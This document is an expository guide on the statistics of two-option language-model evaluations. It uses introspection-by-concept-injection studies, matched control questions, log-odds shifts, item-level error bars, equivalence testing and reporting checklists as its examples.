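*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, July 2026), by three of the same researchers, draws two incompatible conclusions about the yes/no test. The main text reports a correlation of 0.999 between the shifts on the detection and control questions, with an average difference of −0.006 ± 0.033, and concludes that the test is confounded in small models. An appendix reports the same correlation with the control question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", but concludes that the model's "Yes" answers reflect genuine sensitivity to the injection.

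The correlation doesn't support the appendix's conclusion. It means that injections that raised "Yes" more on the detection question also raised it more on the control question. If the injections had affected only the detection question, the shift on the control question would have stayed near zero, and we would have no reason to expect a strong correlation.

A high correlation doesn't prove that the two shifts are equal either. If the detection shift were always twice the control shift, the correlation would be 1, yet half of the detection shift would be specific to the detection question. The relevant measure is the difference between the shifts, which is close to zero in the main text.

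The appendix gives −0.006 ± 0.033 as the average log-odds for the control question alone, which would mean the model thought 1 + 1 = 3 was about as likely to be true as false. The main text gives exactly the same numbers for the difference between the two shifts, so the appendix has probably mislabelled that difference. If so, the evidence supports the main text's conclusion.

In the same paper, training Llama 1B to find the altered sentence raised its average accuracy on that task from 9.6% to 60.6%, where guessing gives 10%. Average accuracy on the strength comparison, which wasn't part of the training, rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. The researchers describe this as generalisation, but 52.2% is close to the 50% that guessing gives. The average mainly shows that the model stopped favouring the weaker injection, although accuracy at the best setting did reach 100%.

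### How a "no" can hide the shift

Evaluators who count only sampled answers can miss a push on a control question that the model almost always answers "no". The table shows the effect of adding the same 3.2 nats from different starting points:

| Log-odds of "yes" before | "Yes" before | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.11% |
| −7 | 0.09% | 2.2% |
| −4 | 1.8% | 31% |
| −2 | 12% | 77% |

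If the log-odds of "yes" start at −4 for the detection question and −10 for the control, 100 samples of each after the injection would give about 31 "yes" answers to the first and probably none to the second. The evaluator might conclude that the injection affected only the detection question, but the control's log-odds could have risen by 6 nats without producing any "yes" answers in 100 samples.

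The forum post *Introspection or confusion?* gives an example from Mistral Small (22 billion parameters). As the injection became stronger, the log-odds of "Yes" rose similarly for the detection question and for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" At a medium strength, the model answered "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second. Anyone who tested only that strength and recorded only the answers would have seen what looked like introspection.

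Lindsey's main control used 20 questions whose answer is "no", half of them factual ("Is Australia larger than Asia?") and half about the model ("Do you get tired?"). The injections didn't make Claude Opus 4.1 say "yes" to them more often. This rules out a push large enough to overturn confident answers, but a smaller push could still change answers the model is less certain about.

Lindsey also asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", a question the model answered less one-sidedly without injection. Injection raised the rate of "yes" from 20% to 42%, about 1.1 nats in log-odds, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. The rest of the increase could reflect a general push towards "yes" or a vague but real detection.

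Lindsey required the model to name the injected concept, which makes the main result harder to dismiss because a push towards "yes" wouldn't supply the right word. However, the injection continued while the model wrote its reply, making words related to the concept more likely. The injection could therefore have produced both the "yes" and the name without the model detecting it.

### When the push depends on the starting point

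Even with log-odds, subtracting the control's shift can mislead if the treatment affects confident answers more than uncertain ones. *Introspection or entropy*, another forum post, calculated this difference for 14 open-weight models. The average was 0.01 nats, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16, but individual results ranged from 4.14 for a small Qwen model to −2.83 for a larger one.

The post found that the size of the shift depended heavily on the starting point. Injections tended to move log-odds towards zero, so confident "no" answers moved towards "yes" and confident "yes" answers moved towards "no". This would be a loss of confidence, not a preference for "yes". The next table compares the two explanations with genuine detection, using invented starting points and effects:

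| Question (starting log-odds of "yes") | Push of 3 nats | Log-odds shrink by 30% | Detection worth 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you detect a thought? (−4) | +3 | +1.2 | +3 |
| Is the Earth flat? (−10) | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Is the Earth round? (+10) | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Was this a control trial? (+4) | +3 | −1.2 | −3 |

If the log-odds shrink, subtracting the "flat Earth" shift from the detection shift gives −1.8, which looks as if the model were denying the injection. With a control that starts at −1, the difference would be +0.9, which looks like detection. The control should therefore start from about the same log-odds as the target.

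Reversing a question's wording cancels a constant push towards "yes", but it doesn't control for log-odds that shrink towards zero. Shrinkage moves the answers to both "Did you detect a thought?" and "Was this a control trial?" as they would move if the model had detected a thought. The evaluator therefore also needs unrelated questions whose log-odds start near −4 and +4.

Log-odds shrinking towards zero can't be the whole explanation in every model, because in Llama 3.1 8B, injections at late layers lowered the log-odds on the detection question by about 0.4, moving them further from zero.

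*Introspection or entropy* also included a test that avoids separate control questions. It asked each model whether it detected a particular concept, then injected either that concept or a very different one. A model that recognised the concept should say "yes" more readily when the two match, whereas a general push towards one answer should be about the same in both cases. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference. This counts against recognition of specific concepts, but the models could still have noticed that something was unusual. The injections also remained active while the models answered, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the injection from the effects of any detection.

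### Controls with room to move

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts while the model processed the first part of a conversation, and stopped before asking about them. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, this raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect injected concepts. Without the document, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

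They used four kinds of control question:

| Kind of question | Example | Largest change in "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Certain "no" or certain "yes" (two kinds) | "Are you a human?" | Under 0.2 points |
| No clear answer | "Does pineapple belong on pizza?" | 8.0 points |
| Common misconception | "Do snakes have eyelids?" | 25.8 points |

The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of about 4.4 nats. The questions with certain answers can't rule out a push of that size, because it would only raise a probability of 0.001% to 0.08%. The questions without a clear answer are more informative. From a starting point of 50%, the same push would raise "yes" to about 99%, far more than the 8 points observed. (This assumes that each question starts near 50%, not just their average.)

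The control questions whose answers are certain test the other explanation, a constant rate of shrinkage. On the detection question, the log-odds shrank by about 90%. The same shrinkage would move a control question's log-odds from −10 to about −0.9, raising its probability of "yes" from almost zero to about 30%. These questions showed no such change. Together, the controls are evidence against both a constant push and a constant rate of shrinkage.

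They don't rule out that the manipulation mainly pushes hesitant "no" answers towards "yes". The misconception questions may be the closest match to the detection question in how hesitantly the model answers "no", and under some prompts their answers shifted more than those to the detection question.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same size. These raised "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors under the same prompts, so an arbitrary disturbance of that size is not enough to produce the larger increase. But this control keeps the question the same, so it can't show whether concept vectors would also raise "yes" on other questions.

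Their strongest evidence against a push towards "yes" comes from asking the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, in random order. Option preferences affected this test too. Under one prompt, the model chose "programming" 99.7% of the time when it was the injected concept, but also 43.0% of the time on average across all nine injected concepts. The researchers therefore calculated mutual information, which measures how much the choice reveals about the injected concept and isn't inflated by a fixed favourite. It was 1.05 bits under this prompt and 1.66 under the best one, out of a possible 3.17.

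The text around an injection can also push the model towards "yes". In Llama 3.3 70B, the document about detection raised the false alarm rate to 97%, and accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%. Evaluators who add explanations or examples to a prompt should therefore check how those additions affect the model's answers without the treatment.

### Controls in the same format

An injection may push the model towards "yes" only on questions about strange experiences, and then ordinary factual controls won't reveal it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested both kinds of control in two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Without an injection, neither model claimed to detect a thought (30 trials for Qwen, 50 for Llama). With injections, detection rates at the best layer reached 53.9% for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama.

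The researchers found little general push towards "yes" on plain questions. Before the injections, Qwen answered "no" to 18 of the 20 questions. Afterwards, it said "yes" less than 3% of the time to each of these except "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", where the rate was 22.7%. "Apple" was also Qwen's most common wrong guess about the injected concept. The researchers also estimated the odds of "yes" from the models' intermediate layers. Injections mostly lowered these odds on the plain questions but raised them, often at least tenfold, on the detection question, even when the final answer was "no". This is evidence against a general push that was present but didn't show in the sampled answers.

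The results were different for questions that copied the format of the detection test. At one of the settings where the detection result looked most convincing, Qwen said 29% of the time that it could feel its hands, after being told that the researcher could switch this sensation on. It also said 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, although it always answered "no" when nothing was injected into Qwen itself.

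Lederman and Mahowald consider the detection effect robust at these settings because none of the controls reached the same rate. But the rates don't show which question the injection moved more. At that layer, the detection rate averaged about 54% across strengths, compared with 16.3% for the cow question, a difference of 1.8 nats in log-odds. If the log-odds of "yes" started more than 1.8 nats lower for the cow question than for the detection question, as they might because the cow question is so absurd, then the injection moved the cow question further. Zero "yes" answers before the injection don't show how far apart the two questions started, so the comparison needs log-odds.

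Subtracting the shift on a similar control question can also underestimate the effect. A model that detects something unusual may become more likely to accept any strange claim about itself, including that it has hands. Part of the control shift would then result from detection. The cow question is less prone to this problem because it isn't about the model.

Prompt length also affects the answers. When Lederman and Mahowald showed Qwen a transcript and asked whether another model had received an injection, it said "yes" less often at some layers than when asked about itself. In an earlier version of their paper, they interpreted this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. But the question about the other model used a longer prompt, and a similarly long prompt about Qwen itself gave equally low rates at early layers, so they lost confidence in that interpretation. With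 a shorter prompt about another model, the rates rose considerably, though they often remained below those for Qwen itself.

They also tested whether correct naming depends on the injection continuing during the reply. Stopping the injection at the end of the prompt hardly changed how often Qwen claimed a detection, but with injection at a later layer, stopping it made Qwen mention the right concept much less often. A correct name is therefore weaker evidence of detection than it seems.

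### Choosing and using matched questions

An evaluator who suspects that a treatment pushes the model towards one answer should:

1. Write several control questions with the same permitted answers, format and approximate length as the target, but to which the treatment is irrelevant.
2. Measure the log-odds of every question without the treatment, and keep controls that start close to the target, ideally within 1 nat.
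3. Add some controls that start equally far on the other side of zero, to distinguish a constant push from shrinking log-odds.
4. Apply exactly the same treatment, at the same place and strength, before every question.
5. For each version of the treatment, subtract the average shift on the controls from the shift on the target, and then average these differences.
6. Report the shifts on the target and the controls as well as the difference, since a difference of 0.1 means something else when both shifts are near 3 than when both are near zero.

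The difference is noisier than either shift, with a standard error about 1.4 times as large if the two shifts have independent errors of the same size. An evaluator who has only sampled answers should choose questions that the model answers "yes" to perhaps 10–90% of the time without the treatment, because otherwise the shifts may be impossible to measure.

If no suitable control exists, a comparative question is often better. The evaluator can make a change in one of two places, ask the model where it was rather than whether it noticed one, and then repeat the test with the change in the other place. Any push towards one answer that is the same in both versions cancels out, without a separate control question.

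## Interpreting and reporting a small effect at near-chance accuracy

Suppose an evaluator runs a crossed test with 40 items, each with its own wording of the two forecasts and the question. The model answers each item 20 times per forecast, 10 times in each option order. It chooses "umbrella" on 776 of 800 rain trials and 744 of 800 frost trials.

### From counts to an effect

The model is right on 776 rain trials and 56 frost trials, or 832 of 1,600 (52%). A test that treats every answer as a coin flip gives p = 0.11, and many evaluators would stop there and report no effect.

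Comparing the two rates gives a different picture. "Umbrella" falls from 97% after rain to 93% after frost, and "coat" more than doubles, from 24 answers to 56. If all 1,600 answers were independent, the gap of 4 points would have a 95% interval of 1.9 to 6.1 and a p-value of about 0.0002. In log-odds:

after rain: ln(776/24) = 3.48

after frost: ln(744/56) = 2.59

The option preference b is the average of the two log-odds, 3.03, and the context effect δ is their difference, 0.89. A model with the same context effect but no option preference would have log-odds of about 0.44 after rain and −0.44 after frost, and its accuracy would be 61%.

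That 61% is a prediction, not a corrected score. It assumes that δ would stay the same without the preference, which the evaluator can check by testing the model on new items with more evenly matched options. The pooled shift of 0.89 may understate the average shift within items, because pooling items with different preferences shrinks the estimate.

### Why items are the unit of inference

The calculation above wrongly treats 20 answers to one item as independent evidence about forecasts in general. All 20 respond to the same wording, so if that wording makes the model say "coat", it will do so repeatedly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that a standard error pooled over all the repeated answers is wrong for this reason, and recommends averaging the answers to each question first. In a crossed test, the evaluator should calculate the difference between the two forecasts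 for each item, then measure how much those 40 differences vary.

The table shows two invented sets of results with the same totals. In the first, the extra "coat" answers come from many items, none of which changes by more than four answers. In the second, two items go from no "coat" answers after rain to 16 out of 20 after frost, and the other 38 don't change. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| | Many items | Two items |
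|---|---|---|
| Items with more "coat" answers after frost | 22 | 2 |
| Items with fewer | 5 | 0 |
| Items with no change | 13 | 38 |
| Gap in points, trials as the unit | 4.0 (1.9 to 6.1) | 4.0 (1.9 to 6.1) |
| Gap in points, items as the unit | 4.0 (1.9 to 6.1) | 4.0 (−1.6 to 9.6) |
| Gap without the two items that changed most | 3.3 | 0 |

The trial-level analysis uses only the totals, so it can't distinguish a difference spread across many items from one that comes entirely from two. Treating items as the unit hardly changes the interval in the first case, but in the second it makes the interval more than twice as wide, so that it includes zero.

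With only 40 items, even the item-level intervals are approximate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the normal distribution for tests with fewer than a few hundred datapoints, including tests with grouped questions. Didenko and colleagues cite a usual minimum of about 50 groups for standard errors that adjust for grouping, because with fewer groups these errors tend to be too small. A sign test avoids the problem by counting only how many items moved each way. It gives a p-value of about 0.0015 when 22 items move one way and 5 the other, and 0.5 when 2 move one way and none the other.

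In the two-item case, it would be misleading to report that the forecast shifts the model's log-odds by 0.89, because the shift is about 5 nats on two items and there is no sign of one on the rest. The two items can't just be ones where the options were evenly matched, since a shift of 0.89 could not take "coat" from 0% to 80%. Perhaps their frost forecasts included a statement that nobody would need an umbrella. The evaluator should read both prompts, guess what sets them apart from the rest, and write new items with and without that feature.

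Sampling more answers to the same questions wouldn't settle the matter. Didenko and colleagues give the standard formula for how much repeated measurements inflate the variance of an average, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With 20 answers and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 6.7 times as large as for independent answers, so the 20 answers give about as much information as three independent ones. In Miller's example of a true/false test whose questions vary evenly in difficulty, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third. More repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, whereas adding questions can keep reducing it.

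Items can also be less independent than they look. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts paraphrases of a question as the same question and sets this rule in advance. If the 40 forecast items were ten scenarios with four wordings each, they would count as ten units.

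### What different patterns support

Accuracy near 50% is compatible with several patterns in the items, and each needs a different follow-up.

| Pattern | What it supports | What would decide |
|---|---|---|
| No shift: the rates match and no items move consistently | A small or absent effect, but only if the test could have detected a larger one | Token probabilities or better-matched options, then an equivalence test |
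| Consistent shift under a strong preference: most items move the right way | The context, or something that comes with it, moves the answers | Better-matched options, to see whether accuracy rises as predicted, and control questions, to rule out a general push |
| Mixed shifts that cancel: items move both ways by more than repeated runs do | The context affects the answers, but not in one direction | New samples of the same items, to see whether each keeps its direction, then new items grouped by the suspected cause |
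| Reversed shift: most items move the wrong way | A response to some unintended feature of the context, or an error in the test | A check of the answer key and option orders, then contexts reworded to remove the suspected feature |

Shifts in opposite directions are easy to miss because their average looks like no effect. Fitch found that deleting a repeated phrase strengthened the preference for the first document by 0.40 nats under neutral headings. Under headings that marked the source's authority, the estimate was 0.11 nats in the other direction and could have been zero. The average of the two, 0.145 nats, wasn't significant, but it described neither condition well, because the 0.51-nat difference between them was clearly significant.

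Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, shows that a small difference in accuracy can hide many differences on individual questions. Two compressed versions of the same model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 maths problems, but only the first was right on 9.1% of the problems and only the second on 8.5%. Among 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, 145 showed identical accuracy, and in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In a forecast test, the evaluator should likewise report how many items moved in each direction alongside the average.

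Some movement in both directions is sampling noise, especially with 20 answers per item. Running the items again helps to separate noise from real effects, because noise doesn't consistently shift the same items in the same direction.

### A directional effect is not proof of competence

Even if most items move the right way, the model may not be doing what the test is meant to measure. Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, built a task that can check this. A model sees two lists of ten objects and learns that two of them, one from each list, form a secret pair. To help someone else find the pair, it must choose a description, such as "about the size of a football", from a fixed set.

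The best-fitting description isn't always the most helpful. For a grapefruit and a faucet, "football" fits best, but it also fits many of the other objects, so "chicken egg" rules out more of the wrong pairs. Huynh could calculate how helpful each choice was, on a scale where the most helpful description scores 1. Always choosing the best-fitting description would score 0.69 on average, and choosing at random would score 0.46.

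Huynh first tested whether the models' choices depended on the objects at all. A common check is whether a model makes the same choice when the options change order, but a model that picks one description 93% of the time, whatever the objects, will do so about 87% of the time (0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 0.87). Huynh therefore subtracted the agreement expected from each model's overall preferences alone. The remainder was positive in all 21 combinations of seven small models and three scoring rules, so every model was responding to the objects.

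In 8 of the 21 combinations, or 11 after correcting for the number of tests, the choices were not distinguishably more helpful than random ones. One 8-billion-parameter base model had the third-strongest response to the objects but scored only 0.02 above random. In five combinations, the chosen descriptions fitted the pair worse than random choices would. Across all 21, the strength of the response correlated at only 0.30 with the distance from random.

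Huynh notes that these 8 combinations may still differ from random choice, since the intervals extend about 0.06 either way. The main results also come only from the set of descriptions about size, because the other three sets produced no reliable response to the objects. The study still shows that a model can respond reliably to an item without responding to the feature that matters.

A shift towards the correct answer is stronger evidence than Huynh's consistency measure, which ignores direction. But "rain" and "umbrella" often appear together in text, so a model that only associated the two words would also produce a positive δ. The evaluator could compare "Rain tonight, with no chance of frost" with "Frost tonight, with no chance of rain". Both sentences mention rain and frost, so simple word association should have much less effect.

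In *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), five models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, after reading reviews about irrelevant matters such as packaging. Praise for the wrong product raised its probability by 19.2 points, and criticism of the same product raised it by 17.1 points. Most of the effect therefore came from which product the reviews mentioned, not from what they said about it. Without the criticism result, the shift would have been easy to mistake for a response to a recommendation.

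### High accuracy without recognition

A strong preference can also make a model look better than it is. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models whether they had written certain texts. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so one that always answered "no" would score 90%. A model that answered "no" to 95% of its own texts and 95% of the other models' texts would score 86% without recognising its own writing.

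Average accuracy was 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500 words. Both figures are lower than a model would score by always denying authorship, so comparing them with a chance level of 50% would be misleading. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed to have written a text, while GLM claimed nearly half of them, most of which it hadn't written.

Bai and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of its own texts to which it answers "yes". No model reached 30%. But F1 also depends on the model's preference, because always answering "yes" would give 18% and always answering "no" would give 0. A better measure here is the difference between how often a model answers "yes" to its own texts and to other texts.

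Bai and colleagues conclude that the models consistently fail at self-recognition. Their results show that the answers are a poor guide to authorship, but are weaker evidence that the models can't tell the texts apart. If a model nearly always says "no", its answers can differ little between its own texts and others'. GPT-5's reasoning on one text supports this caution, as it leaned towards "no" to avoid claiming authorship without certainty. They also asked the models to pick the author from a list of ten, which had a similar problem. Accuracy was 10–11%, close to guessing, and at least 94% of the choices went to GPT or Claude models.

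*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) changes the test by telling the model that half the texts in the sample are its own, which should reduce default "no" answers. The study also controls for text quality, because a model may claim as its own any text it considers well written.

### Does a hidden tendency matter in deployment?

One objection to this analysis is that users receive answers, not log-odds. The model in the worked example gives the wrong advice after 93% of frost forecasts, so a company choosing a weather assistant would be right to reject it. It would be wrong to advertise the model as 61% accurate based on how it might behave without its option preference.

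The objection also helps check claims of harm. If a biased sentence changes a model's log-odds but almost never its answer, the sentence has little immediate effect on users. Evaluators can also find some important effects without sensitive measures. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of everyday workplace decisions, reading about failures or successes elsewhere changed the choices of some commercial models by 40 to 50 points.

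The objection is right for a product whose prompt and settings never change, and in that case the answers should come first. But developers often change prompts and settings, and the preference can change with them. Fitch concluded that the strength of the preference for the first document is a property of the prompt template, not the model. In Huynh's task, letter labels removed every sign that the models were responding to the objects, and in several combinations a model chose the same letter every time. Position lock can fall when the client changes, and the threshold for answering "yes" in FlipAct shifted a lot after training.

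A cue that seems harmless under one prompt could matter a great deal under another. If a new prompt removed the umbrella model's preference but left δ at 0.89, the gap between its two rates would grow from 4 points to 22. In the product test, irrelevant reviews raised the average probability of choosing the wrong product from 9.1% to 19.9%. This shift of about 0.91 nats is almost the same as in the worked example, but it more than doubled the error rate. The comparison is rough because the percentages are averages over models and tasks.

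A changed preference can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. When Zheng and colleagues told five models to evaluate external information critically, the effect of reading reports of failures fell by 37%, from 14.1 percentage points to 8.9. But the effect shrank mainly because the instruction made the models more cautious even without the reports. Their rate of choosing the less cautious option fell from 43% to 34% without the reports, and by only about 3 points with them. Zheng and colleagues call the risk of mistaking such a baseline shift for better use of information "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness".

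A hidden tendency may not emerge under another prompt, because δ may change along with the preference. An evaluator who warns that an effect could grow under another prompt should test plausible alternatives and report both the answers and the log-odds for each.

### When a null result is justified

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the context has no effect, since a small enough test will miss almost anything. Claiming a null requires evidence that any effect is too small to matter. An equivalence test provides it:

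1. Before collecting data, choose the smallest effect that would matter. This is the margin.
2. Calculate a 90% interval for the effect, with items as the unit.
3. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none was based on a numerical margin declared in advance.

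The number of items needed for 80% power, if the true effect is zero, is about

n = [(1.645 + 1.28) × SD / margin]²

SD is the standard deviation of the effect across items. Singh's version uses 0.84 instead of 1.28, which gives only about 60% power because both one-sided tests must succeed. If the measured shifts have a standard deviation of 1 nat, a margin of 0.5 nats needs about 35 items and a margin of 0.25 nats needs about 137. A set of 40 items could therefore support a claim that the average shift is below half a nat, but not a much tighter bound.

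An equivalence test can also fail in two ways. Fitch tested whether position effects were smaller than 0.15 nats, and none of the ten conditions passed. In eight, the whole interval lay beyond the margin, so the effect was too large to treat as negligible. In the other two, the interval crossed the margin, so the effect could have been smaller or larger than 0.15 nats.

An evaluator who didn't choose an equivalence margin in advance can still report which effect sizes the data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls the limits exclusion bounds and doesn't treat them as proof of equivalence. It calls a result inconclusive when a bound is larger than the smallest effect that would matter.

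The margin must also be on the right scale. With b = 6 and δ = 1, the two rates of "umbrella" differ by only 0.26 percentage points. A large enough test with a margin of 2 points would correctly find the rates equivalent, even though the forecast changed the odds by a factor of 2.7. A margin in percentage points suits a claim that users see no difference, but a claim that the context has no effect on the model at all needs a margin in log-odds. Saturated answers can't support that second claim.

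In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered models' internal activations and asked the models whether anything had changed. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials from two models, the AUC was 0.5007, and the data ruled out an advantage over chance of more than 0.15 percentage points. A third model, trained to report such changes, correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials. A positive control like this makes a null result much more convincing because it shows that the procedure can detect the ability when it is present.

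But about two-thirds of the pairs came from Qwen2.5-7B, which answered "no change" on every usable trial in a smaller test. An answer that almost never varies will produce a narrow interval around chance whether or not the model detected the alteration. In that test, Qwen's stated confidence averaged 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 without one, which separated the two conditions with an AUC of 0.647. Ferrara therefore claims a null result only for the yes/no answers.

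The treatment of unreadable replies also affected the estimate. Ferrara's main analysis dropped any pair with a reply that the scoring program couldn't read. Counting those replies as failures to detect a change moved d′ from 0.004 to −0.122, because alterations produced more unreadable replies. The results still supported the claim that the models couldn't detect the changes, but neither the sign nor the size of the small remaining effect meant much.

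### What a report should state

A report on a two-option test should give:

- The model version, client or host, full prompt, temperature and reasoning setting.
- The numbers of items, contexts, option orders and samples, and which of these the analysis treats as independent.
- The rate of each answer in each context, as well as accuracy.
- The option preference and context effect in log-odds, with intervals based on items.
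- How many items moved each way, and whether the result survives without the few that moved most.
- How many items always got the same answer, and how many showed position lock.
- How the analysis scored refusals and unreadable replies, and whether another reasonable rule changes the result.
- For a null result, the margin, when the evaluator chose it, and evidence that the test could have detected a larger effect.
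- The answers to every item, so that others can repeat the analysis.
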